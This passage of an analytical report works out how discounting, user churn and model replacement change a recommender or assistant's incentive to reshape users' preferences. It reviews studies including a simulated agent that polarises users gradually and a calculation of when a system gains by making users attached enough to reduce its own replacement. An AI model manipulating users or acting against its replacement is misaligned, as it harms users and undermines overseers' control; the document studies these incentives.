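In the closer bargain with β = 0.95 and γ = 0.95, shaping is worth 8.05 now, 8.12 one step later and 7.72 two steps later. The naive system postpones shaping forever because waiting one more step always looks better by 0.07. The sophisticated system takes into account that it may also delay at the next step, and it accepts a delay of one step but not two.

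In the two stable arrangements that do not involve chance, the system would act either at every odd step or at every even step. In both, it shapes the person's preferences after a delay of at most one step, and the criterion does not determine which one occurs. Lattimore and Hutter find the same two arrangements for an agent with a two-step window and a reward that keeps growing. They treat this lack of a unique answer as another reason to prefer time-consistent weights.

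With hyperbolic weights, the wait can be much longer. For k = 0.4, shaping now is worse than shaping after a delay of 1 to 151 steps, but better than shaping after 152. A sophisticated system can therefore settle on acting at every 152nd step, so it may wait up to 151 steps before acting. This delay can't be inferred from the system's break-even sacrifice, which is infinite.

A committed hyperbolic system shapes the person's preferences at the eighth step after it begins, as it first planned. It also becomes more patient over time, because it keeps measuring every date from its starting point. If a new opportunity comes τ steps after the start, the system will act immediately only if the sacrifice is at most g(τ + 1/k). With k = 0.4 and g = 1, that limit is 2.5 at the start and 102.5 a hundred steps later, while a naive system's limit stays at 2.5.

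How a developer uses the criterion therefore matters as much as the choice of k. A system that replans at every step, always discounting from the present, is naive. Training that scores whole episodes, with discount weights counted from the start of the episode, favours a committed policy. Two systems with the same discount function could treat the same person very differently, and the difference would grow as the interaction went on.

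An observer may find it hard to tell from behaviour alone what a system is trying to achieve. In a study of inferring an agent's rewards from its choices, Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all episodic environments, different rewards can produce the same behaviour under the agent's discount function but call for different behaviour under another, unless the two functions shrink by the same proportion over the first step. So even unlimited observation of a system that always stops halfway might not reveal what a more patient system with the same rewards would do.

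(Hyperbolic weights can also arise when nobody knows how likely the reward stream is to end, and in that case they need not lead to changes of mind.)

### Do language models discount this way?

Researchers have tested language models with the kind of questions psychologists ask people. In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of one to sixty months. From its choices, the researchers estimated, for each delay, the sum it would value as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted these estimates closely and an exponential one fitted poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size while the exponential fit got worse. But the main comparison left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models with a measurable discount function.

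Many language models may not have a discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open models choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later, with amounts up to $85 and delays up to six months. A person who discounts the future requires a larger premium to wait longer. Most of the models did not, and the premium that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 required even fell as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, requiring larger premiums for longer delays.

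These results do not directly contradict the finding that a hyperbolic curve fits larger models better than an exponential one. Tak and colleagues tested fairly small models, used smaller sums and shorter delays, and did not compare hyperbolic with exponential curves. But the results show that one cannot assume that a language model discounts in any orderly way.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and money later. Qwen3-4B's answers correspond to a k of 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people, so the model looks much more patient than a person. Under the postponement rule with one step per day, the model would accept an immediate sacrifice of up to 400 times the daily gain, and a person would accept up to 77 times.

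The number changed with the method, however. When the researchers raised or lowered the later sum until the model changed its answer, they got an average k of 0.076, which would allow a sacrifice of only 13 times the daily gain. When they asked the model to reason first, it often chose the immediate money no matter how large a later sum they offered. In one case it chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week. On a different question, its reasoning favored taking the money today, but it then chose to wait.

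Rios-Sialer and colleagues consider it an open question whether a hyperbolic curve describes language models. The question can't be answered from their values of k, because the calculation of k assumes a hyperbolic curve.

They also searched a related version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for the parts that affect whether it chooses short-term or long-term options. Several methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, especially the attention component of layer 24, which combines information from different parts of the text. Adding a suitable pattern of activity at layer 22 made the model's odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times higher.

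But the same model failed a simple test of planning. The researchers asked it to choose between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid more in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the first could pay out in time. The model chose the ten-year investment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Several leading commercial models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

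Instructions also affect a model's choices. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared models' choices under prompts that emphasised the future and prompts that emphasised the present. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later rewards when prompted to focus on the future. A single measured value of k may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

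Even a stable pattern in such answers would not show what sacrifices a model's training had rewarded. A model may have learned to answer like a hyperbolic discounter from text written by people, while its training gave no weight to anything that happened after each response. Its choices about money would then show it giving up earlier rewards for later ones at some rate of exchange, but the break-even sacrifice in its training would still be zero. To find out whether a model postpones or abandons attempts to change a person's preferences, researchers would have to observe it over many exchanges with the same person, in a setting where the attempt requires giving up some reward, and none of these studies did so.

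## User departure and model replacement as discount factors

Most of the calculations so far assume that the person stays and the same system keeps serving them. But users cancel subscriptions and developers retire models. Either event can end the reward stream at an unpredictable time, which makes later reward worth less even if the objective has no explicit discount factor.

### Why a constant chance of ending works like γ

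The survival probability, s, is the chance that the stream continues for one more step. Suppose it is the same at every step. The present reward is certain, the next step happens with probability s, the one after that with probability s², and the step t steps away with probability s^t. If the system earns r_t when that step happens and nothing when it doesn't, its expected total is

r₀ + s·r₁ + s²·r₂ + …

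This is the exponentially discounted value with s in place of γ.

*The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function*, a page of lecture notes, derives the same weights from the length of the stream. The stream lasts exactly n steps with probability (1 − s)s^(n−1), and the expected total is the average over all lengths. The reward at step i counts only if the stream lasts at least i steps, which has probability s^(i−1), so that is its weight. The notes assume that rewards are bounded, which allows us to change the order of the sums.

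If the objective also has an explicit γ, the two weights multiply to give (γs)^t. The break-even sacrifice is then

gγs/(1 − γs).

In the closer bargain, where c = 10 and g = 1, a system with no discounting would accept any sacrifice if the person never left. If the person has a 5% chance of leaving at each step, the break-even sacrifice is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Shaping at once is then worth 209 and doing nothing is worth 200, so shaping is better. If there is also an independent 5% chance per step that the developer replaces the model and the reward stops, the reward continues only when neither event happens. This lowers s to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and the break-even sacrifice to about 9.3. Shaping is now worth 101.8 and doing nothing is worth 102.6, so doing nothing is better.

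| Break-even sacrifice when g = 1 | Stream never ends early | s = 0.95 | s = 0.9025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | no limit | 19 | 9.26 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 99 | 15.81 | 8.39 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 19 | 9.26 | 6.01 |
| 30 steps at full weight | 29 | 14.71 | 8.78 |

Departure also limits the sacrifice that the two previously unlimited criteria would accept. With a 5% chance of departure, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.4 breaks even on shaping at once at a sacrifice of only about 4.1. In the closer bargain, its best date for shaping moves from 8 steps away to 20, and it still postpones forever.

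If the only user is certain to leave eventually, every policy has an average reward of zero, so the average-reward criterion can't be used to choose between them. If instead a new user with the original preferences arrives whenever one leaves, the system has to make the sacrifice again for each user. The gain lasts for 19 further steps on average, so the break-even sacrifice is 19. In the closer bargain, shaping every new user gives an average reward of 10.45 per step instead of 10.

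Some engineers take the discount factor to be a statement about lifetimes in the first place. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That works out at a γ of about 0.999998, which would justify a sacrifice of about 490,000 times the hourly gain. Shwartz, in *Death and Discounting*, also treats the discount factor as a model of a random lifetime, but warns that a sum of several discounted costs with different factors generally describes partial information, not several time scales. (This matters when nobody knows the departure rate.)

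The proof requires that nothing the system does affects when the stream ends, a condition Dewanto and Gallagher state explicitly. The condition holds when a server fails, but not when a user leaves because the recommendations were bad.

### When the system can affect who stays

If the system's actions affect whether a user leaves, the chance that the user stays differs between policies, and a single discount factor cannot represent it. More general forms of discounting let the factor vary. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* gives each transition between states its own discount, and *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses seven axioms of rational choice to derive a discount factor that depends on state and action.

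Suppose that shaping brings no extra reward per step, so the person still scores each later step at 10, but it raises their chance of staying from 0.95 to 0.96. Doing nothing is worth 10/0.05 = 200. Shaping at once earns 0 now, and with probability 0.95 the person stays for a future worth 10/0.04 = 250, so it is worth 237.5. The system would sacrifice up to 47.5 of immediate reward to shape the person, although g is zero and the usual formula gives a break-even sacrifice of zero.

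This calculation also depends on the reward the system gets from an ordinary step. With a fixed survival probability, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of all policies equally, so only c and g matter. Once survival depends on the policy, a positive constant favours whichever policy keeps the person longer. With the sacrifice still at 10, the change in loyalty is worthwhile only if the reward from an ordinary step is more than about 2.1. If that reward were negative, the system would do better to drive the person away. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a constant shift in reward adds exactly a term for the probability of survival.

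The shaping step can also drive people away. In the original deal, with a gain of 1 per step, suppose the person has a 0.95 chance of staying at every step except the shaping step, where the chance is p. Shaping at once is then worth p × 11/0.05 = 220p, and doing nothing is worth 200, so shaping is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.909. With c, g and the later departure rate unchanged, shaping is better if the chance of leaving at the shaping step is the ordinary 5%, but worse if it is 10%.

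These two effects can combine in a worrying way. If the people who remain are also more loyal afterwards, with a survival probability of 0.96, shaping is worth 275p and is better than not shaping whenever p is above 0.727. The system would therefore shape preferences even if a quarter of its users left in that one step.

A system usually has to learn what makes people leave. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks that an outside observer can interrupt, as when a person stops a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. Its algorithm estimates how the system's behaviour leads to interruption and adjusts the discount factor accordingly.

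Designers can use the same mechanism against unwanted behaviour. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lowers the chance of continuing when the system violates a constraint. The ending is part of the model and need not correspond to a physical failure. A designer could treat shaping as a violation, though the paper is not about preferences, and multiply the weight of all later reward by 0.9 each time it happens. In the closer bargain, each later step would then count as 9.9 instead of 11. Doing nothing gives 10, so shaping would be the worse choice at every γ below 1. By contrast, a one-time penalty had to grow from 9 to 989 as γ rose from 0.95 to 0.999. A larger gain can require a smaller factor. If g were 10, each later step would earn 20, and only a factor of ½ or less would deter the system at every γ.

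### Recommenders that can lose their users

Several groups have included user departure in models of recommendation. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that serves a sequence of users of unknown types. (A bandit is a problem of choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs.) If a user clicks on a recommended item, the recommender earns a reward of 1 and the user stays. If the user doesn't click, they leave with a probability that depends on their type and the item's category.

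The chance of survival is therefore 1 minus the product of the chance of a missed click and the chance of leaving after a miss. If a user clicks half the time and leaves after 10% of misses, survival is 0.95. An item the same user would click only 20% of the time lowers survival to 0.92. In this model, a recommender that gives up clicks also loses users, so c alone understates the loss.

In one of their examples, 40% of users are of type x and 60% are of type y, and the session ends the first time a user doesn't click on a recommendation. Type x users click on the first category with probability 0.5 and on the second with probability 0.4. For type y users, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.39. The best policy recommends the second category until the seventh iteration and then switches to the first for good, because users who have kept clicking are more likely to be of type x. This policy earns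 only about 0.00001 more clicks per user than always recommending the second category.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also give learning algorithms for recommenders that don't know these probabilities in advance. With one type of user, or with two types and two categories, the total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of users, so the shortfall per user approaches zero.

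In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) model a recommender that is given how much each type of user likes each category, but not the current user's type. A like gives a reward of 1 and the session continues, while a dislike gives no reward and the user leaves. They had described the model a few months earlier in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*.

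| Chance of a like | First type (half of users) | Second type (half of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A myopic recommender picks category 2, which has an average chance of a like of 0.8, against 0.525 for category 1, and earns 4.01 likes per user. The best policy always recommends category 1 and earns 9.55. It earns less at the first step and immediately loses 90% of the second type of user, but the users of the first type who stay give enough likes to more than make up for this. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the best policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

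No one's preferences change in this example, but the average chance of liking category 1 among the users who remain rises from 0.525 to 0.87 after one step, because most of those who disliked it have left. A researcher looking for preference shaping in the logs of a real recommender could mistake this loss of users for a change in preferences.

One of their proofs converts part of survival into a discount factor. They take the highest probability of a like for any user type and category, here 0.95, and use it as γ. For each recommendation after the first, they divide the probability of a like by 0.95 and use the result as the probability of staying. The first recommendation keeps its original probability because standard discounting starts at the second. For example, category 2 keeps a user of the first type with probability 0.79, which becomes a discount factor of 0.95 times a remaining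 survival probability of about 0.83. The total value is unchanged. The discount factor accounts for the risk of departure that no recommendation can prevent, and the remaining survival probability accounts for the risk that the recommender can influence.

They prove that, in a broad class of cases, the best policy eventually settles on one category. Their planning algorithm was faster than SARSOP, a standard solver, when there were many types of user, but slower when categories greatly outnumbered types. It was also faster at every size they tried using types and categories built from a million film ratings by 6,040 people. But they derived the chances of a like from average ratings and assumed that a dislike makes a user leave, so the experiment doesn't show when real viewers leave.

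### A deployed system that discounts between sessions

Kuaishou, a short-video platform, uses a recommender trained to bring users back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes its reward, which depends on return time (the time between sessions), watch time and interactions. The discount factor for return time is 1 between requests in the same session and 0.95 between sessions.

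They discounted only between sessions because the reward for a quick return arrives only at the end of a session. If each session had ten requests, discounting at every request would give a return ten sessions away a weight of about 0.006, instead of about 0.6.

Applying the discount factor of 0.95 between sessions, rather than at every request, also greatly raises the break-even sacrifice. Suppose each session has ten requests, and a system makes a sacrifice at the first request in return for a gain at every later one. The nine remaining requests in that session have full weight and later sessions add 190, so the break-even sacrifice is 199 times the gain. If the factor applied at every request, it would be 19 times the gain.

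In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, users of a basic version with γ = 0 returned after 2.001 days on average, and the share who returned the next day was 0.596. With γ = 0.9, the figures were 1.961 days and 0.601. The full system reached 1.892 days and 0.618, but it also had other improvements. In a live test against a widely used method for tuning rankings, users opened the app 0.45% more often after 100 days, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. Cai and colleagues consider these effects large at that scale.

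The discount factor of 0.95 was chosen because it performed best, not because 5% of users left between sessions. The system also has a direct incentive to affect when people return, so we can't treat departure here as independent of its actions. A recommender could earn this reward by serving existing tastes better or by making people want the app more. The experiments did not measure which happened.

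### Manipulation when users can walk away

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), models both user departure and changing preferences. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 and 1. Recommended content moves this belief towards the content's own position if the two are close, and away from it if they are far apart. A user's satisfaction rises after every click and falls after every recommendation without one. Once satisfaction drops below a threshold, the user may leave, and the chance of leaving grows as satisfaction falls further.

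Sparr trained one agent with a reward of 1 for any click and a penalty of 1 if the user left. A second agent was rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and a third only for clicks on moderate content. For comparison, one recommender chose content at random, and another used 25 recommendations to test what a user clicked on, then served the most successful category. All five served the same 1,000 users for up to 500 steps.

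| Recommender | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Find the favourite and serve it | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Trained on all clicks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Trained to polarise | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Trained to depolarise | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The polarising agent learned to start with mildly partisan content and move to extreme content once the user was engaged. It pushed most users to one end of the scale, but nearly half of those who started in the centre left, as they were furthest from either end. The depolarising agent also had difficulty keeping users who started at the extremes.

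Sparr considers the lower click rates and extra departures a strong argument against deploying such agents. But compared with ordinary training, the polarising agent lowered the click rate by only one percentage point and raised departures by three, which an operator who wanted polarised users might well accept. Users left the polarising agent at an average rate of only about 0.04% per step. If departure were the only reason to discount the future, that rate would justify an immediate loss of up to about 2,500 times the gain per step. Departure mattered mainly for the users who were hardest to change.

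The simulation shows that an agent can learn to change users' beliefs gradually enough that most users stay. But Sparr chose the rules for both belief change and departure, so we can't use it to estimate how many real users would leave. The agent trained on all clicks also pulled users' beliefs towards two peaks, one on each side, without any reward for doing so.

### When a new model takes over

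When a model is replaced, the user may continue the next day with its successor. Whether replacement acts as a discount depends on what happens to the reward afterwards. Suppose that at each step the user has a 5% chance of leaving and the model has an independent 5% chance of being replaced.

| After replacement | Factor per step | Break-even sacrifice when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stops | 0.9025 | 9.26 |
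| A successor keeps the changed user, and its reward counts | 0.95 | 19 |
| A successor keeps the changed user, but its reward does not count | 0.9025 | 9.26 |

If reward stops when the model is replaced, later steps count only if the user has stayed and the model is still in use, so the two discount factors multiply. If the changed user stays on with a successor model and the objective includes the successor's reward, replacement adds no discount. For example, if a company replaces its recommender every week but judges each version by its effect on the user's lifetime clicks, the horizon lasts as long as the user stays.

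When the successor's reward doesn't count, the first model would make the whole sacrifice but might receive only part of the gain. Its calculation leaves out the steps after the replacement, so its break-even sacrifice is the same as if the reward had stopped. The two situations are quite different for the person, who still has the changed preferences after a replacement and is now served by the successor.

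A successor might also lose the gain, for example by restoring the person's old preferences. If the successor's reward counts, this works like fading, because the ordinary reward of 10 per step continues but the extra 1 does not.

How a developer estimates later reward can decide which case applies. If the training data follow a user's account across several versions, an action by one model gets credit for what its successors earn. If each version's records end when it does, the action gets no such credit. (Selection across generations of models can have a similar effect even if no objective counts the successor's reward.)

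The cases also differ in whether a system has a reason to influence its own replacement. Suppose shaping brings no gain per step but makes users so attached to the model that its chance of replacement falls from 5% to 3%. If reward stops with the model, or the successor's reward doesn't count, shaping immediately is worth about 115 and doing nothing about 103. If the successor's reward counts, shaping gains nothing and loses 10.

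Some users became attached enough to OpenAI's GPT-4o to resist its retirement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model catered to people's preferences so well that it led them to fight for its survival. Their campaign shows that a model's effect on users can influence its replacement, but not that training rewarded GPT-4o for preventing its replacement.

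### Real lifetimes in months

Official retirement schedules show roughly how long models last. If a model lasts L months on average and has the same chance of retirement every month, its monthly survival probability is 1 − 1/L and the break-even sacrifice is L − 1 times the monthly gain. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent page, and a schedule Google Cloud published in spring 2026. For Anthropic and OpenAI models, the starting date is the one in the model's name.

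| Model | Start | Retirement, past or planned | Months | Factor per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 | 0.917 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 | 0.923 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 | 0.929 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | 0.938 |
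| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 | 0.966 |

All these factors are above 0.909, so if each step is a month, replacement alone would not make the closer bargain a bad one. These dates are for developer access, and a company can withdraw a model from its own apps on a different date.

A constant monthly risk also describes the end of a model's life poorly, because the end date is fixed once notice is given. For generally released models, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI normally promises at least six months. The break-even sacrifice is at most five times the monthly gain with six months left, and at most one month's gain with two months left.

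Users of a retired model usually have a successor to move to. Anthropic recommends a replacement for each retired model, although requests to the old one fail until the developer switches. Google Cloud offers names that automatically point to the latest stable version, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a notice from 1 December 2026 about automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 models. So the usual question is whether the successor's reward counts. Before retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic promised to keep old models' files (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the process), but keeping a model's files does not by itself continue its reward stream.

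Retention figures can be converted to discount factors in a similar way. If a share R of users remains after m months, the monthly factor is the m-th root of R. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* reported in January 2025 that 71% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers remained after six months, which gives 0.945 per month. For streaming, Antenna's *Q1'26 State of Subscriptions Report* (2026) puts average churn, the share of subscribers who cancel, at 4.6% for premium services in 2025, and MediaPost's *Netflix Monthly Subscriber Churn Still Lowest At 2%* gives figures for individual services. Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI's Revenue Miss Is a Warning Shot for Every AI Startup* relays a finding that AI apps keep 21.1% of annual subscribers and other apps keep 30.7%. I treat these as the shares remaining after a year when converting them here.

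| Service | Factor per month | Break-even sacrifice, in monthly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 0.98 | 49 |
| Premium streaming, average for 2025 | 0.954 | 20.7 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0.945 | 17.0 |
| Starz | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| Other apps, annual subscribers | 0.906 | 9.7 |
| AI apps, annual subscribers | 0.878 | 7.2 |

The last two figures are the roughest, because people with annual plans mostly leave at renewal rather than at a steady monthly rate. Cancelling a subscription also may not end the reward stream, since some people keep using a free version or subscribe again later.

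With monthly steps, the closer bargain is worthwhile at ChatGPT Plus's retention rate if we ignore replacement, and over GPT-5's 16-month life if we ignore departure. Counting both gives a discount factor of about 0.885 per month and a break-even sacrifice of about 7.7, so the bargain is no longer worthwhile. If the successor's reward counts, the break-even sacrifice returns to 17, its value when we ignore replacement.

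These numbers depend on the length of a step. Someone who uses an assistant 60 times a month and has a 0.945 probability of staying each month has a survival probability of about 0.99905 per exchange. The break-even sacrifice is then about 1,050 times the gain per exchange. That is nearly the same total as 17 monthly gains, but a system whose objective counts later conversations could give up that much in a single one for a small, lasting improvement in the rest.

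An average can also hide large differences between users. ChatGPT Plus would keep 71% of subscribers after six months if each had a 5.5% chance of leaving every month, or if 29% left quickly and the rest never left.

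## Unknown departure rates: hyperbolic weights without changes of mind

When users differ in loyalty, a system does not know how likely a new user is to leave, so it has to average over the possible departure rates. A known, constant rate would give exponential weights, but an average over different rates does not, and one such average gives exactly the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt). A system with these weights can still keep to its plans.

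### Averaging over departure rates

Suppose half of new users have a 50% chance of leaving at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. On average, 30% leave at the first step. Of those who remain, 24% leave at the second, and this share keeps falling towards 10%. It falls because the users most likely to leave tend to go first, even though no user has become more loyal.

In 1998, Peter Sozou showed which spread of departure rates gives the hyperbolic curve. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build a learning agent on his result. Let λ be the hazard rate in continuous time, so that a user with rate λ is still present after t steps with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the system does not know λ but gives it an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The expected survival probability is then

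∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

The same result holds in discrete steps. Let h be a user's chance of leaving at each step, and suppose that h follows a Beta(1, m) distribution, whose density is m(1 − h)^(m−1) for h between 0 and 1. A larger m means more loyal users. A user stays for t steps with probability (1 − h)^t, so expected survival is

∫₀¹ m(1 − h)^(m−1+t) dh = m/(m + t).

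This is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1/m. The two calculations rest on the same assumption, because if λ is exponential with mean 1/m, the chance of leaving within one step, 1 − e^(−λ), follows Beta(1, m).

Other distributions of the rate give other curves. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, average over a gamma distribution of rates with mean r and shape n, which gives (1 + rt/n)^(−n). When n = 1, this is Sozou's hyperbola. As n grows, the distribution narrows around r and the curve approaches an exponential.

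After six months, 71% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers remain. A Beta curve with m of about 14.7 months fits this figure as well as a constant 5.5% monthly risk of leaving does. After two years, however, 38% of subscribers would remain under the Beta curve and 25% under the constant risk.

### What a system learns when the user stays

A user who has stayed for e steps is probably one of the more loyal ones. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies its original density for h by (1 − h)^e, the probability of staying that long, and rescales the result. This turns Beta(1, m) into Beta(1, m + e), so the weight on reward t steps away becomes

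(m + e)/(m + e + t).

At the start, the weight on that date was m/(m + e + t). The new weight is larger by a factor of (m + e)/m, which does not depend on t, so all the remaining weights have grown by the same factor. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that a person with an uncertain lifetime who updates by Bayes' rule will keep to their plans if and only if they discount time itself exponentially. This holds for any pattern of risk that the lifetime will end, even one that rises for each individual. Suppose each user's departure rate grows by 5% a month, perhaps out of boredom, and the starting rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1 per month. The average rate among the remaining users still falls, from 0.1 towards 0.05, because users with higher rates tend to leave sooner, which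 more than offsets the growth in each user's rate.

Halevy notes that an unknown discount rate, unlike an unknown hazard rate, does lead to changes of plan. A developer might average several discount factors because nobody knows how much the future ought to count. A user's continued presence is no evidence about that, so it gives the system no reason to update the weights on those factors.

### Waiting eight steps and then acting

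In the closer bargain, c = 10 and g = 1, so if m = 2.5, then k = 0.4. A system that restarts the same curve at every step always plans to shape the person's preferences eight steps ahead, so it never shapes them.

A system that updates makes the same plan at first. But if the user is still there after one step, its best date is seven steps away. After five steps, the best date is three steps away, and the system acts at the eighth step.

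To see why, compare shaping now with shaping one step later. If the user leaves in between, waiting saves the sacrifice c, which would have been wasted. If the user stays, waiting loses one step of the gain g. After e steps, the average chance of leaving is 1/(1 + m + e) and the average chance of staying is (m + e)/(1 + m + e). Shaping now is therefore better once

g(m + e) > c.

With m = 2.5, this first holds at e = 8.

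| Steps the user has stayed | Share of users still present | Average chance of leaving next | Largest immediate sacrifice, updating | Largest immediate sacrifice, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 28.6% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 38.5% | 13.3% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 23.8% | 8.7% | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11.1% | 4.3% | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 102.5 | 2.5 |

The updating system shapes only users who have stayed long enough to suggest that they are unlikely to leave. Given each user's chance of leaving, it would shape only those with a chance below 1/11. Only 21% of new users are below this threshold, but 63% of those who stay for eight steps are. By waiting until then, the system avoids giving up reward to shape the 76% of users who leave earlier. The longer a user stays, the more reward the system will give up to change them.

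The plain hyperbolic curve includes enough very loyal users to make both the expected stay and the break-even sacrifice infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that a gamma distribution of departure rates with a shape above 1 keeps the total of bounded rewards finite. In discrete steps, a similar change is replacing Beta(1, 2.5) with Beta(2, 5), which has the same average initial chance of leaving but fewer very loyal users.

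The break-even sacrifice for shaping a new user immediately is then only 5, so the closer bargain is not worthwhile. An exponential discounter in that position would never shape. The updating system plans to wait 15 steps (16 would be just as good) and then shape the users who remain. Only 7% are left by then, but the break-even sacrifice for them has risen to 20. When the departure rate is unknown, a sacrifice that is too large today may be acceptable later, even though c and g have not changed.

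### Present bias from a single early risk

The present-biased weights 1, βγ, βγ² and so on can also arise without any change of mind. Halevy gives an example with two kinds of promise, one that is always kept and one that never is. The equivalent for a recommender is a user who leaves right after the first step with probability 1 − β and otherwise stays for good. With an ordinary discount factor γ, this gives exactly those weights. But once the user has stayed past the first step, that risk is over, and the weights from then on are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

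In the earlier two-stage change with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the naive present-biased system began but never finished. The system with an early risk also begins, because it starts with the same weights. If the user is still there at the next step, the system then has the weights of an ordinary exponential discounter, so it finishes.

### An agent built from many discount factors

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on exponential discounting, because it lets them calculate the value of one state from the value of the next with a fixed γ. Fedus and colleagues get round this by writing the hyperbolic weight as an average of exponential ones:

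1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1).

Here w is the Beta density again, written for the chance of staying instead of the chance of leaving. Because values are sums of weighted rewards, the hyperbolic value of any fixed policy is the same weighted average of its exponential values. Fedus and colleagues approximate the integral with a finite set of discount factors. A single neural network estimates a value for each factor, and the agent acts on the weighted sum of these values. They choose more of the factors near 1 but cap the largest to keep learning stable, and this cap makes the approximation less accurate.

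They first tested this in Pathworld, where an agent makes one choice between several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. In each test episode, they drew a hidden hazard rate for the agent from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, which set its risk of dying at each step. The agent trained with the discounting but without any hazard.

| How the agent discounted | Mean squared error in its values |
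|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Best single γ tested | 0.566 |

With γ = 0.975, an exponential agent picked the right path but misjudged the paths' values. By the formulas, it would value the 16-step path at about 2.67, when the true value is 2.22. The advantage of hyperbolic discounting depended on the distribution of hazard rates. When the rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975.

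Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, and improved its results in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned values for many discount factors and acted on the values for only one did nearly as well. They conclude that the improvement came from learning about several horizons at once, not from acting on hyperbolic values.

Their agent does not update its estimate of the hazard. The hidden rate stays the same throughout an episode, so each step the agent survives is evidence that the rate is low. But the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone and combines the exponential values with the same weights at every step. The consequences could not show up in Pathworld, because the agent makes only one decision there.

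The closer bargain does reveal them. The person's state stays the same while the system waits, so an agent of this kind faces the same values at every step. If it learns the value for each γ by ordinary Q-learning, the combined value of waiting with k = 0.4 is always higher than the combined value of shaping. It would therefore wait as long as the person stayed, like the system that restarts its curve.

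### Agents that keep track of time

Schultheis and colleagues later criticised the fixed policy and corrected it by making both the value and the policy depend on how much time has passed. They weight a reward at a later date by the probability of surviving until then, given survival so far. Their method works in continuous time and can also estimate a discount function from an agent's decisions. They tested it on two simulated problems.

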